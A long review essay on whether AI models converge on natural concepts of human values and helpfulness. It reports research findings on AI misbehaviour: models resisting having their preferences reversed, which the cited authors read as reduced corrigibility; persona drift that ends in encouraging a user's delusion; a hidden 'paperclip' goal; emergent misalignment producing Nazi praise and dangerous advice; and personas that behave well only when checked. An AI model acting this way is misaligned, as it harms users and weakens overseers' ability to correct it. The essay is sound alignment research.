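In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they also compared untrained copies with random parameters. The untrained models were more similar to one another than the trained ones were, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Chance can inflate CKA in wide models, but neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

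Usama and Chang infer that models start out alike because they share an architecture, and that training drives them apart. An untrained network has no concepts, so a high similarity score alone isn't evidence of shared concepts. But the result doesn't rule out that trained models share some. Even if training makes models less similar overall, the similarities that remain can reflect what they learned from the data.

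Trained models were also more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most of them got right (0.830), though the pattern was reversed in mathematics. The overall pattern fits poorly with the idea that models become similar because they are getting closer to the truth.

In each model, Usama and Chang looked for the earliest layer from which a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models evidently take in a question in similar ways but produce their answers differently. Some of the later difference may arise because each model is preparing to output a word from its own vocabulary.

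A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was right 66% of the time on other models, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 63% of the time. When Usama and Chang removed the information the probe relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed. So even where models share some information, they may hardly use it.

Another method comes closer to the subject of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which is translation between different agents' concepts. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and train only a simple layer between them. If the combined network performs well, the second network can use the first one's representations after a simple translation. Huh and colleagues review several experiments in which this worked, including some that joined a vision model to a language model. Usama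 and Chang note that it tends to succeed in early and middle layers and fail in late ones.

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that none of these methods can determine what a representation stands for. They draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised. If something in the brain responds to dogs and also to a horse seen in bad light, it could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog, or horse in bad light" and always be right. Measuring how well it correlates with dogs doesn't show which of these it represents. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how later parts of the system use the representation and which uses lead to success.

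One model might represent what helps the user while another represents what the user will praise, and their neighbour lists would still match on everyday requests.

### Moral concepts

Most of the evidence so far concerns photographs, captions and exam problems. Probes detect ten of Schwartz's values in several models, which shows that each model represents those values, but a probe can succeed in two models that arrange the values quite differently.

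*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examined that arrangement using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. The study measured the similarity between the internal directions for six foundations, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the foundations seem to have a common moral component. That component might also reflect emotional tone, since descriptions of cruelty and betrayal are upsetting as well as moral. The directions did not form the two groups the theory predicts, one for concerns about individuals, such as care and fairness, and the other for concerns that hold communities together.

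This is a weaker match with human psychology than the partial fit to Schwartz's circle. The theory may be wrong, since psychologists' groupings are only attempts to describe human values. Either way, if many models shared the same arrangement that the theory didn't predict, they would have converged on something that doesn't correspond to a theory people use.

The same model can make different moral judgments in different languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave models moral dilemmas in several languages and compared the results with the decisions and values of people who speak them. It found only sparse and inconsistent links between the models' decisions and those values, so the models don't appear to be adapting to each community's values. A model may still represent fairness in much the same way in every language, even if its verdicts about what is fair differ.

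Researchers have also found a common direction for the Assistant in three models, and similar directions for misaligned behaviour across models, but these are again language models with much the same background.

### Preferences that grow alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared what models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 language models to choose between two of them. They swapped the order of the options to reduce its influence. Then they looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much a model values each outcome, that would reproduce its choices. In their method each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

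P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a difference into a probability. If the utilities predict choices the researchers held back, the model's preferences are coherent.

More capable models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. More capable models also had utilities more similar to each other's, including across model families. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suggest that the main cause is overlapping training text.

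Some of this trend could come from measurement noise. A weak model that is nearly indifferent, or confused by the question, gives noisy answers, and noise hides whatever two models have in common. A standard formula describes the effect:

measured similarity ≈ true similarity × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a model's measured utilities that isn't noise. Suppose the true similarity between any two models is always 0.8. If small models have a reliability of 0.3 and large ones 0.9, the measured similarity rises from 0.24 between small models to 0.72 between large ones, even though their underlying preferences are no more alike. This is a real possibility because Mazeika and colleagues found that smaller models are less coherent. Correcting for reliability would show how much of the trend remains.

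### Whose preferences?

Models could agree closely with one another and still disagree with people. Mazeika and colleagues report several preferences that few people would endorse. They inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These findings don't show that all models make the same trade-offs.

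Other results do concern trends across models. More capable models were more averse to futures in which someone had reversed their preferences, especially their strong ones. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a decline in corrigibility, though they stress that it doesn't mean the models actively resist correction. More capable models were also generally more averse to gaining power by coercion, which most people would welcome. On American policy, most models' preferences clustered in one part of the political range, while those of the simulated politicians used for comparison were more spread out.

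This mixture is hard to explain if models are converging on a single natural concept of human values. It is easier to explain if they are learning both good and bad preferences from similar text and similar post-training. But a model can represent human values without sharing them, and Mazeika and colleagues' questions measure the model's own choices, so they test its concept of human values only indirectly.

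It is also unclear how far these preferences govern behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the measurement with seven models and found that a single ranking predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing. But in behavioural experiments based on those rankings, the preferred outcomes failed to work as incentives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that Mazeika and colleagues relied on stated preferences about mostly abstract or unrealistic outcomes, and instead studies choices between real tasks. It also cites work that found models' revealed preferences to be only moderately coherent.

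Mazeika and colleagues report some evidence on the other side. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. These are still stated preferences, though, because the models only said what they would choose.

### Are the models different enough?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about a wide range of learners, but these studies cover a narrow range of models. Nearly all the language models use the same basic architecture, the transformer. They learn from overlapping collections of text, written by people and in part by other models, and developers sometimes train one model on another's answers. Agreement between these models is therefore poor evidence that very different learners would form the same concepts.

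Even the broader studies have this problem. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 14 models from four families, but these are the base and post-trained versions of seven models. Another language model helped write the moral scenarios, which people then checked.

Experiments cited by Usama and Chang give direct evidence that models' representations become more similar when their training data and tasks overlap. Bangachev and colleagues found that models agree more about common English words than rare ones. Their statistical explanation is that a model makes smaller errors in what it learns about a word when it is trained on more examples of it. On that account, the agreement about common words shows convergence on something real. But two models are also more likely to have been trained on the same sentences containing common words, so they may agree because they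 copied the same text.

Developers' choices could also produce convergence. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that perform and reason like people, and that available hardware favours certain designs. Models might therefore resemble humans and one another even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

The human brain is a more independent learner. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 brain-imaging studies, most of which tested how well a simple linear formula could predict a person's brain activity from a language model's internal activity. Several found that larger models gave better predictions, but when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, that advantage shrank or even reversed. In another study, training models on moral reasoning or directly on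 brain recordings did not consistently improve the match. Even a perfect match would not be fully independent evidence of convergence, because the models learned from text that humans produced.

Vision and language models share less training data than two language models do, since one learns from pixels and the other from words. Comparing them gives the best evidence that fairly different learners pick up some of the same structure, although people took the photographs and wrote the captions. But these comparisons have the least to do with values, which photographs rarely show. The studies of moral concepts and preferences are more relevant to values, but they compare only language models. No study here compares very different learners on a concept like helpfulness.

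A better test would be to train models of several designs on separate bodies of text, with no machine-written material and as little shared subject matter as possible, then check whether their concepts of helpfulness include the same fine distinctions. Agreement would be much harder to attribute to copying. If the concepts differed, researchers could add the same text to every model's training and see which kinds of text made the concepts converge, which would show what the concept depends on.

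The confound matters less if the next model also learns from human text, because it will probably acquire much the same moral concepts as current models, whether or not those concepts are natural in Wentworth's sense. But agreement between today's language models is weak evidence about what concepts a system would form if it learned mainly by trial and error, with little human text.

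## Whether the helpful assistant is already present in pretraining text

Human writing is full of people who help others for a living. Tutors explain fractions to pupils, consultants work out what their clients need, and clerks help people find the right form. A base model that predicts such text well has to predict what these people say, so it may learn the role of helper before post-training. Post-training would then only have to select that role from the many the model can play, which should take far less data than teaching it from scratch.

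### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the idea to earlier writers. In their account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate a wide range of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

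In one example, a Claude base model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, and in the model's continuation he writes her a lukewarm reference. A model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows to write such continuations reliably.

Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is:

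P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) × P(examples | persona)

Suppose a base model assigns a 20% chance that the Assistant is a conscientious tutor and an 80% chance that it is a bored clerk. Developers would reward 90% of the tutor's answers and 60% of the clerk's, so each rewarded answer multiplies the odds in favour of the tutor by 1.5. After ten such answers, the odds have risen from 1:4 to about 14:1, which makes the tutor's probability about 94%. Ten examples are therefore enough to pick out a tutor the model can already simulate, though far too few to teach it how a tutor explains fractions.

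Marks and colleagues offer several reasons to expect post-training to reuse existing personas. Many developers believe post-training teaches models little that is fundamentally new. Simulating personas is also a very flexible way to produce purposeful behaviour, since a model that can write many characters with many goals can be adapted to write one more. Almost all post-training consists of conversations in which a knowledgeable, polite person could plausibly have written the Assistant's replies. Learning algorithms probably favour adapting mechanisms that already work, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands.

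Comparisons of models before and after post-training support the idea that the helpful assistant is already present in pretraining text. Tools that break a base model's activity into features usually still work on the post-trained version. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

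But post-training must do more than select a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a user's message, in which the user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Results were similar across many variants, while the base model usually stayed near 50% for each outcome. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions about a coin flip in the user's message, where the Assistant wasn't speaking.

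A system could also mislead people without simulating a dishonest character. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar. Or it could usually play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, who knows nothing after 2020, when the Olympics come up. Neither Alice nor Bob lies, but the user still gets a false impression of what the model knows. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains, and think the share may fall as post-training grows.

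### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant among the other characters a model can play. They studied three post-trained models with open weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). With another model's help, they listed 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to oracle and ghost, and wrote five prompts for each role to make a model adopt it. They then asked 240 questions designed to bring out differences in character, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Each combination of prompt and question produced one response, for a total of 1,200 per role. They also collected 1,200 responses from each model in its ordinary Assistant persona.

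Lu and colleagues used a language model to rate how well each response fitted its role, and discarded the failures. For each role, they averaged a model's internal activity over the remaining responses to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 of these directions accounted for 70% of the variation.

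The first component was very similar in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants near one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans near the other. The roles' positions on this component correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. The later components were less similar. On the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. On the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component had almost nothing in common with theirs.

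The default Assistant sat almost at one end of the first component. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer end. On the next nine components it was closer to the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the default Assistant, and this direction was close to the first component.

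This is some evidence that different models organise characters in the same way, but the models had all learned from similar text and were given the same roles and questions. Post-training also gives every assistant a default manner, and playing a ghost takes a model further from it than playing a reviewer does. The first component could be so consistent because it mostly measures how far a model has moved from this default, in which case it might not exist before post-training.

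Lu and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis on Gemma's base model, and found nearly identical components. However, they recorded the base model's activity as it processed responses written by the post-trained model, rather than having it play the roles itself. The result shows that a base model distinguishes a consultant's answer from a bard's when it reads them, which is unsurprising because the two differ in vocabulary, tone and even punctuation.

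Their second test is more informative, because the base models wrote the text themselves. The team took the Assistant Axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it at different strengths to the activity of the corresponding base models, to push them towards the Assistant. Each base model completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times per opening at each strength. As the push grew stronger, the models more often described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and less often religious or spiritual ones. They also more often mentioned agreeable traits, such as being friendly, kind or helpful.

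The axis therefore already represented something like "helpful professional" in the base models. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis comes mainly from human helpers in the pretraining text and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

Being a helpful professional isn't the same as serving someone's aims. Evaluators, examiners and reviewers are among the roles nearest the Assistant end of the axis, and their work is often to find fault. In Qwen, caregivers, counsellors and healers stand out instead on the third component, where the Assistant isn't near either end. The axis might track a calm and methodical manner more closely than concern for the person asking. It also doesn't separate good characters from bad ones very well. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

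### Conversations that pull a model out of the role

The Assistant Axis affects how models behave. When Lu and colleagues steered the post-trained models away from the Assistant end of the axis, the models became more likely to take on other identities completely. Qwen, asked to act as an economist, ordinarily explained that it was a language model, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

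Ordinary conversation can have a milder version of the same effect. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users with different backgrounds, and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. They measured each tested model's position along the axis as it replied. The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when the user was working through emotional problems or pressing them about the nature of AI. The drift occurred in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

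The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position on the axis fairly well, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation, but it predicted the change from the previous reply poorly. So the drift seems to depend mainly on what the user has just said, and a practical question can bring the model back. In one conversation, a prompt had made Qwen play a broker of illegal trading tips. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

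Drift can do harm. One simulated user believed that they had discovered a new kind of machine consciousness. Qwen was cautious at first, but by the time the user mentioned that their family was worried, it was telling them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another conversation, Llama encouraged a distressed user who wanted to leave the world behind. A model can learn the role of the devoted confidant who agrees with everything from the same novels and forums where it learned the role of the consultant.

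The models stayed in the Assistant role when users asked for a checklist or a code fix, where doing what the user asked was usually enough to be helpful. They drifted from it in emotional conversations, where a helpful person would have had to consider the user's interests beyond what they said. This fits the view that following clear instructions is a more stable concept for a model than helpfulness, but the experiment wasn't designed to compare the two, and the emotional conversations differed from the coding ones in many other ways.

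To keep models in the role, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position along the axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activity's position along it, and τ is the minimum. If the position is below τ, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise it changes nothing. The team tested this in Qwen and Llama on prompts that use a made-up persona to get harmful answers. The method cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability. In the replayed conversations, the models suggested contact with other people and no longer encouraged the delusion.

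Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties models to the Assistant persona. They did not test the most capable models available or any that used step-by-step reasoning, so today's leading systems may stay in that persona more reliably.

### Following instructions with hardly any tuning

If base models already contain the helper role, it should take very little to bring it out. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues at Stanford tested this for instruction-following. Developers normally teach models to follow instructions through instruction tuning, which means training a base model on pairs of instructions and good responses.

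In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the instructions from 1,030 instruction-response pairs and trained two base models on the responses alone, so the models never saw which request each response answered. They then gave the models new instructions, and another language model compared the answers with those of a version of the same model tuned on both instructions and responses. An equally good model would win 50% of the comparisons. After training on responses alone, Llama-2-7B won 43%, compared with 2% for its base model, and OLMo-7B won 44%, compared with 5%.

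The base models must therefore have learned which responses suit which instructions. Hewitt and colleagues confirmed this by checking whether a model gave the response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to a different instruction. The Llama base model did so 80% of the time and the tuned version 77%. Base models still seem to lack a tendency to respond at all, because many other continuations are more likely than a good answer.

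Even training on one narrow kind of response improved instruction following. Llama, trained only to write poems from their titles, won about 23% of comparisons on general instructions. It wrote poems when asked for them but gave fairly normal answers to most other requests. Training on arithmetic problems, recipes or short programs also worked to some extent. The exception was a model trained on records of chess games, which answered almost every request with more chess moves.

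Finally, the team skipped training altogether and wrote three rules by hand. One gradually raised the probability of ending the response as it got longer, another penalised words the model had already used, and the last made fixed changes to the probabilities of 15 words. They combined the rules with the base model by multiplying probabilities:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next word, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A word is likely only if it has reasonable support from both the base model and the rules. With these rules, Llama won 24% of comparisons. The rules contain no information about what anyone wants, so any understanding of the instructions that the answers show must come from the base model.

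Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instructions and responses in pretraining data, which would make the results less surprising. They can't rule this out for Llama, but the results were similar for OLMo, whose developers did not deliberately include such data.

This is good evidence for selection, but only of a limited kind of instruction-following. To prefer the right response to a random one, a model mostly needs to recognise that a request about tiramisu goes with a text about mascarpone. It is harder to do what the principal meant, or to notice that an instruction is unclear and ask about it, and a single answer to a simple request tests neither ability. The experiments show that base models can readily give relevant answers, but not whether they also contain Herd's careful employee, who checks before acting.

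OpenAI's early instruction-tuned models followed instructions in languages that their tuning examples barely covered. Some people took this as a sign that instruction-following is a natural abstraction. On this view, a model that learns to follow instructions in English picks up the general concept and applies it in German. A sceptic could reply that these models could already translate and write competent German, and that those abilities fully explain the result. Presumably the models would have failed if the instructions had been in an unfamiliar code. It is also unclear whether any of Wentworth's arguments predicts the result.

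The sceptics are probably right that the result can be explained without a theory of natural abstraction. It does suggest that the model represents a request in a way that doesn't depend much on the language, which is one thing we would expect of a good concept. But it concerns generalisation within one model, so it gives little evidence about whether a different kind of learner would form the same concept.

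People can also carry out a new task as soon as they hear it described. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) treats instruction tuning as a machine counterpart of this ability. The networks learned from text in which people constantly give and follow instructions, so their ability may come from ours. The similarity would be evidence for naturalness if brains and networks had developed the ability independently.

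### A character with no precedent

The human helpers in the training text differ from an AI assistant in important ways. A consultant, for example, has a career and a home, remembers last week's meeting, and can't talk to a million clients at once. When developers first asked base models to play a helpful AI, no record existed of how such an AI behaved.

In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the Assistant's creators left it badly underspecified. They described it in a few words, such as helpful, honest and harmless, and the model had to guess the rest. Anthropic researchers published an early version in 2021, using a prompt that contained fourteen sample conversations. Even before that, players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on a language model, had set up conversations with "an advanced AI who is friendly and very helpful". Descriptions like these leave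 out what the character cares about when nobody is asking it for help and how it feels about its makers.

On this view, the Assistant gradually acquired a fuller personality as people wrote about chatbots and later models trained on that writing. In replies to readers, nostalgebraist adds that nearly all the noticeable traits of today's assistants were either chosen by people, perhaps without much thought, or filled in by models where people had left gaps. Nostalgebraist would like developers to write a complete character and treat it accordingly. Helpfulness would then follow from who the character is, so developers wouldn't need a separate training signal for it.

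One reader replied that Anthropic already does something like this by training Claude on a long description of its character. The reader also proposed training a model to be consistent with everything Abraham Lincoln wrote, reasoning that Lincoln's character must be coherent because he was a real person. If a model trained on an invented character had problems that the Lincoln model lacked, the invented character probably wasn't coherent enough. In a later post, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports an impression that assistants are becoming less coherent as they become more capable.

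The early experiments support both sides. In 2021, a prompt with fourteen conversations got base models to behave as rudimentary assistants. There were not yet many chatbot transcripts to copy, so the models must have drawn on something else, most likely text showing helpful people. But a character that can explain fractions like a tutor may still be undefined in every way that an AI differs from a tutor.

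Marks and colleagues list traits they would want in an assistant but that rarely appear in fiction, including comfort with being turned off or modified. Good employees accept correction, but the tutors and consultants in training text aren't content to let clients rewrite their personalities. Text about human helpers may therefore give a model a good start on helpfulness and following instructions, but little help with corrigibility, which includes accepting changes to itself.

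### Hostile machines and chatbot transcripts

The characters in pretraining text that most resemble an AI assistant are other AIs, and many of the famous ones are murderous. Post-training quickly establishes that the Assistant is an AI, so a model might fill in the rest of the Assistant's character from HAL 9000 or the Terminator.

For example, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and started its private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Turning everything into paperclips is a stock goal for AIs in takeover stories, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training would reward it. The model seems to have supplied a goal that suited an AI in a story.

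More recent training text also contains a lot of chatbot writing. According to *mode collapse*, an entry on Gwern Branwen's website, ChatGPT's output has spread so widely that even models without its kind of post-training imitate its style. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so the helpful professional that Lu and colleagues found in these base models may have come partly from earlier chatbots. The therapists and consultants in the completions suggest a human source but don't prove it.

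The presence of AI transcripts in pretraining text also weakens the case that the Assistant is a natural abstraction. Suppose one company's early choices had produced a curt assistant that never apologised. Later models from separate companies would have learned from its transcripts that AI assistants are curt, and their agreement would reflect this shared history. Researchers could test how much of the Assistant comes from such history by training base models on text from before 2022 and looking for the same axis. Readers of *the void* proposed similar experiments, though one of them noted that the supply of digital text shrinks quickly as one goes back in time.

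### Changing what the text says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested directly whether stories about AI shape the Assistant. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which the team had removed most documents that discussed AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

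The team then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. The team kept the remaining questions, which came from textbooks, out of the documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

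| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Situations they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations they had not covered, while the bad examples had only a small effect that did not extend to those situations. Removing discussion of AI also helped, so ordinary text does seem to make models expect worse behaviour from an AI.

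Guessing at random would give 50% in every cell. The model trained on ordinary text scored close to that, which fits nostalgebraist's claim that the character is underspecified. The same averages could come from a model that was indifferent on every question or from one that had firm but conflicting tendencies on different questions. In either case, training on ordinary text had not produced a reliably good AI character to select.

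The experiment tested how a model predicts an AI will behave, not whether the model has the concept of good behaviour. All four models were trained on ordinary human stories about honesty and betrayal, but they differed in whether their training data showed AIs behaving honestly. Adding examples of well-behaved AIs could therefore connect the AI character to a concept the model already had.

Good examples worked nearly as well when Tice and colleagues added them only in a short final stage of pretraining. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model that had seen them throughout. Average performance on tests of ability dropped by 2 to 4 percentage points. The study's main weakness is that it tested whether models chose the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The models were too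 small to attempt long tasks. The team also trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Can post-training override the text?

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with most of *the void* but doubted that discussion of dangerous AI matters much. In a comment, he imagined a model with only two personas, one good and one bad. More writing about misaligned AI might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four. Post-training shifts the odds far more than that, so the model would still end up with the persona that post-training favours. In the example of the tutor and the clerk, four more rewarded answers would offset a factor of four.

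Tice and colleagues' results go partly against this. They gave all four models the same post-training, which used more than two million sample conversations and then training on which of two answers is better. When the models were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about good AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. However, the safety examples in this post-training were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests and had little to do with AIs that deceive people or seek power. Leading developers use much more post-training and can aim it at those risks.

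A reply to Hubinger in the discussion of *the void* describes a case where more post-training might not help. Many different characters would behave well throughout training, including some that are only pretending. Suppose one tutor is honest, another flatters pupils whenever nobody will check, and the trainers check every answer. Both tutors then give the same answers in training, so even a million examples would leave the odds between them where the pretraining text had set them.

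Another commenter suspected that real training is too unlike this kind of calculation for such arguments to be reliable. One of Tice and colleagues' results supports this. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs behaved worst before post-training, but afterwards it behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. If post-training only updated the odds between fixed characters, the same post-training examples should have left it behaving worse than that model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which would make it easier for later training to remove.

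## Whether training selects the intended concept or a nearby one

A base model that has learned what people value has also learned what they praise, what they find convincing and what merely sounds kind. Post-training on ratings could lead the model to base its answers on any of these concepts. The second half of *Alignment By Default* is about how likely the model is to end up basing them on human values.

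### Wentworth's window

Raters get tired, miss errors in long answers and favour confident ones, so the concept that best predicts their ratings is the rating process itself, including its mistakes. Wentworth hopes that training can still select human values if the ratings are noisy enough for human values to predict them about as well as the rating process does. A model that already has a simple encoding of human values can then score well by using it as a proxy for the ratings, and training may never find the slightly better solution of modelling the raters.

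The ratings must be good enough to point to human values but too poor for the system to learn how the raters work. An invented example shows how wide this window might be. Suppose a shared prejudice makes the raters contradict human values in 5% of cases, and random slips then reverse 20% of all ratings. A model that uses human values predicts 77% of the ratings, and one that uses the rating process predicts 80%. They account for 0.222 and 0.278 bits of each rating respectively. Suppose too that it takes 50 bits to pick out the model's existing encoding of human values and 1,050 bits to specify the rating process. If training favours whichever concept explains the most after subtracting its own cost, human values do better than guessing after

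50 / 0.222 ≈ 225 ratings

and the rating process overtakes human values after

(1,050 − 50) / (0.278 − 0.222) ≈ 18,000 ratings

Real networks don't calculate this way, though they tend to favour simple solutions. If random slips reverse 40% of the ratings, the window runs from about 2,100 to 180,000 ratings. Noise raises both ends roughly tenfold and hardly changes their ratio, so it only helps developers who stop before the window ends. Developers who keep generating and scoring answers may pass its upper end.

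Wentworth concedes that the window may not exist, because most training objectives are so far from human values that a little data is enough to tell the two apart. In the example, if the prejudice affected 30% of cases, the window would shrink to between about 1,200 and 4,200 ratings.

Developers could try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. But this selects for systems that look good to developers, so the same problem recurs. Wentworth calls the likely result deception, though the system needn't intend to deceive anyone. He puts the chance of success at 10–20% if the process starts from a simple encoding of human values. Even if it worked, nobody would have a sure way to tell.

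The argument also applies to helpfulness and instruction following, because raters make mistakes when they judge whether a system helped someone or followed an instruction.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Training can select a concept much broader than anything in its examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, which is known as emergent misalignment. Its answers included praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

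The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets, and neither caused broad misalignment. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure answers as the original dataset, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Since the insecure code was the same, it can't by itself explain the hostility.

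One possible explanation is that models have a broad concept of good or bad character, and the examples change where the Assistant falls between the two. Marks and colleagues explain the result this way in their persona selection model. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, while someone who supplies them for a class is doing what was asked.

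Two studies complicate the comparison with requested code. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on the requested code, behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question was framed as class material. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nadaf found that the request had no protective effect even on ordinary questions. Versions trained on requested code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on unrequested code. The request slightly changed the first training step in the expected direction, but this effect didn't carry through to the finished models' answers.

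The erosion of safety training can't fully explain why narrow fine-tuning makes models misaligned, although the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reflects that alternative reading. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

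### Looking for the character inside the model

Wang and colleagues also showed that the effect extends beyond code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset made it broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

They then compared the model's internal activity before and after this training, using a tool that breaks the activity into about two million features. From the thousand features that rose most, they chose the ten that gave the strongest control over misalignment. The most important of these, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave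 better. The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the comparison.

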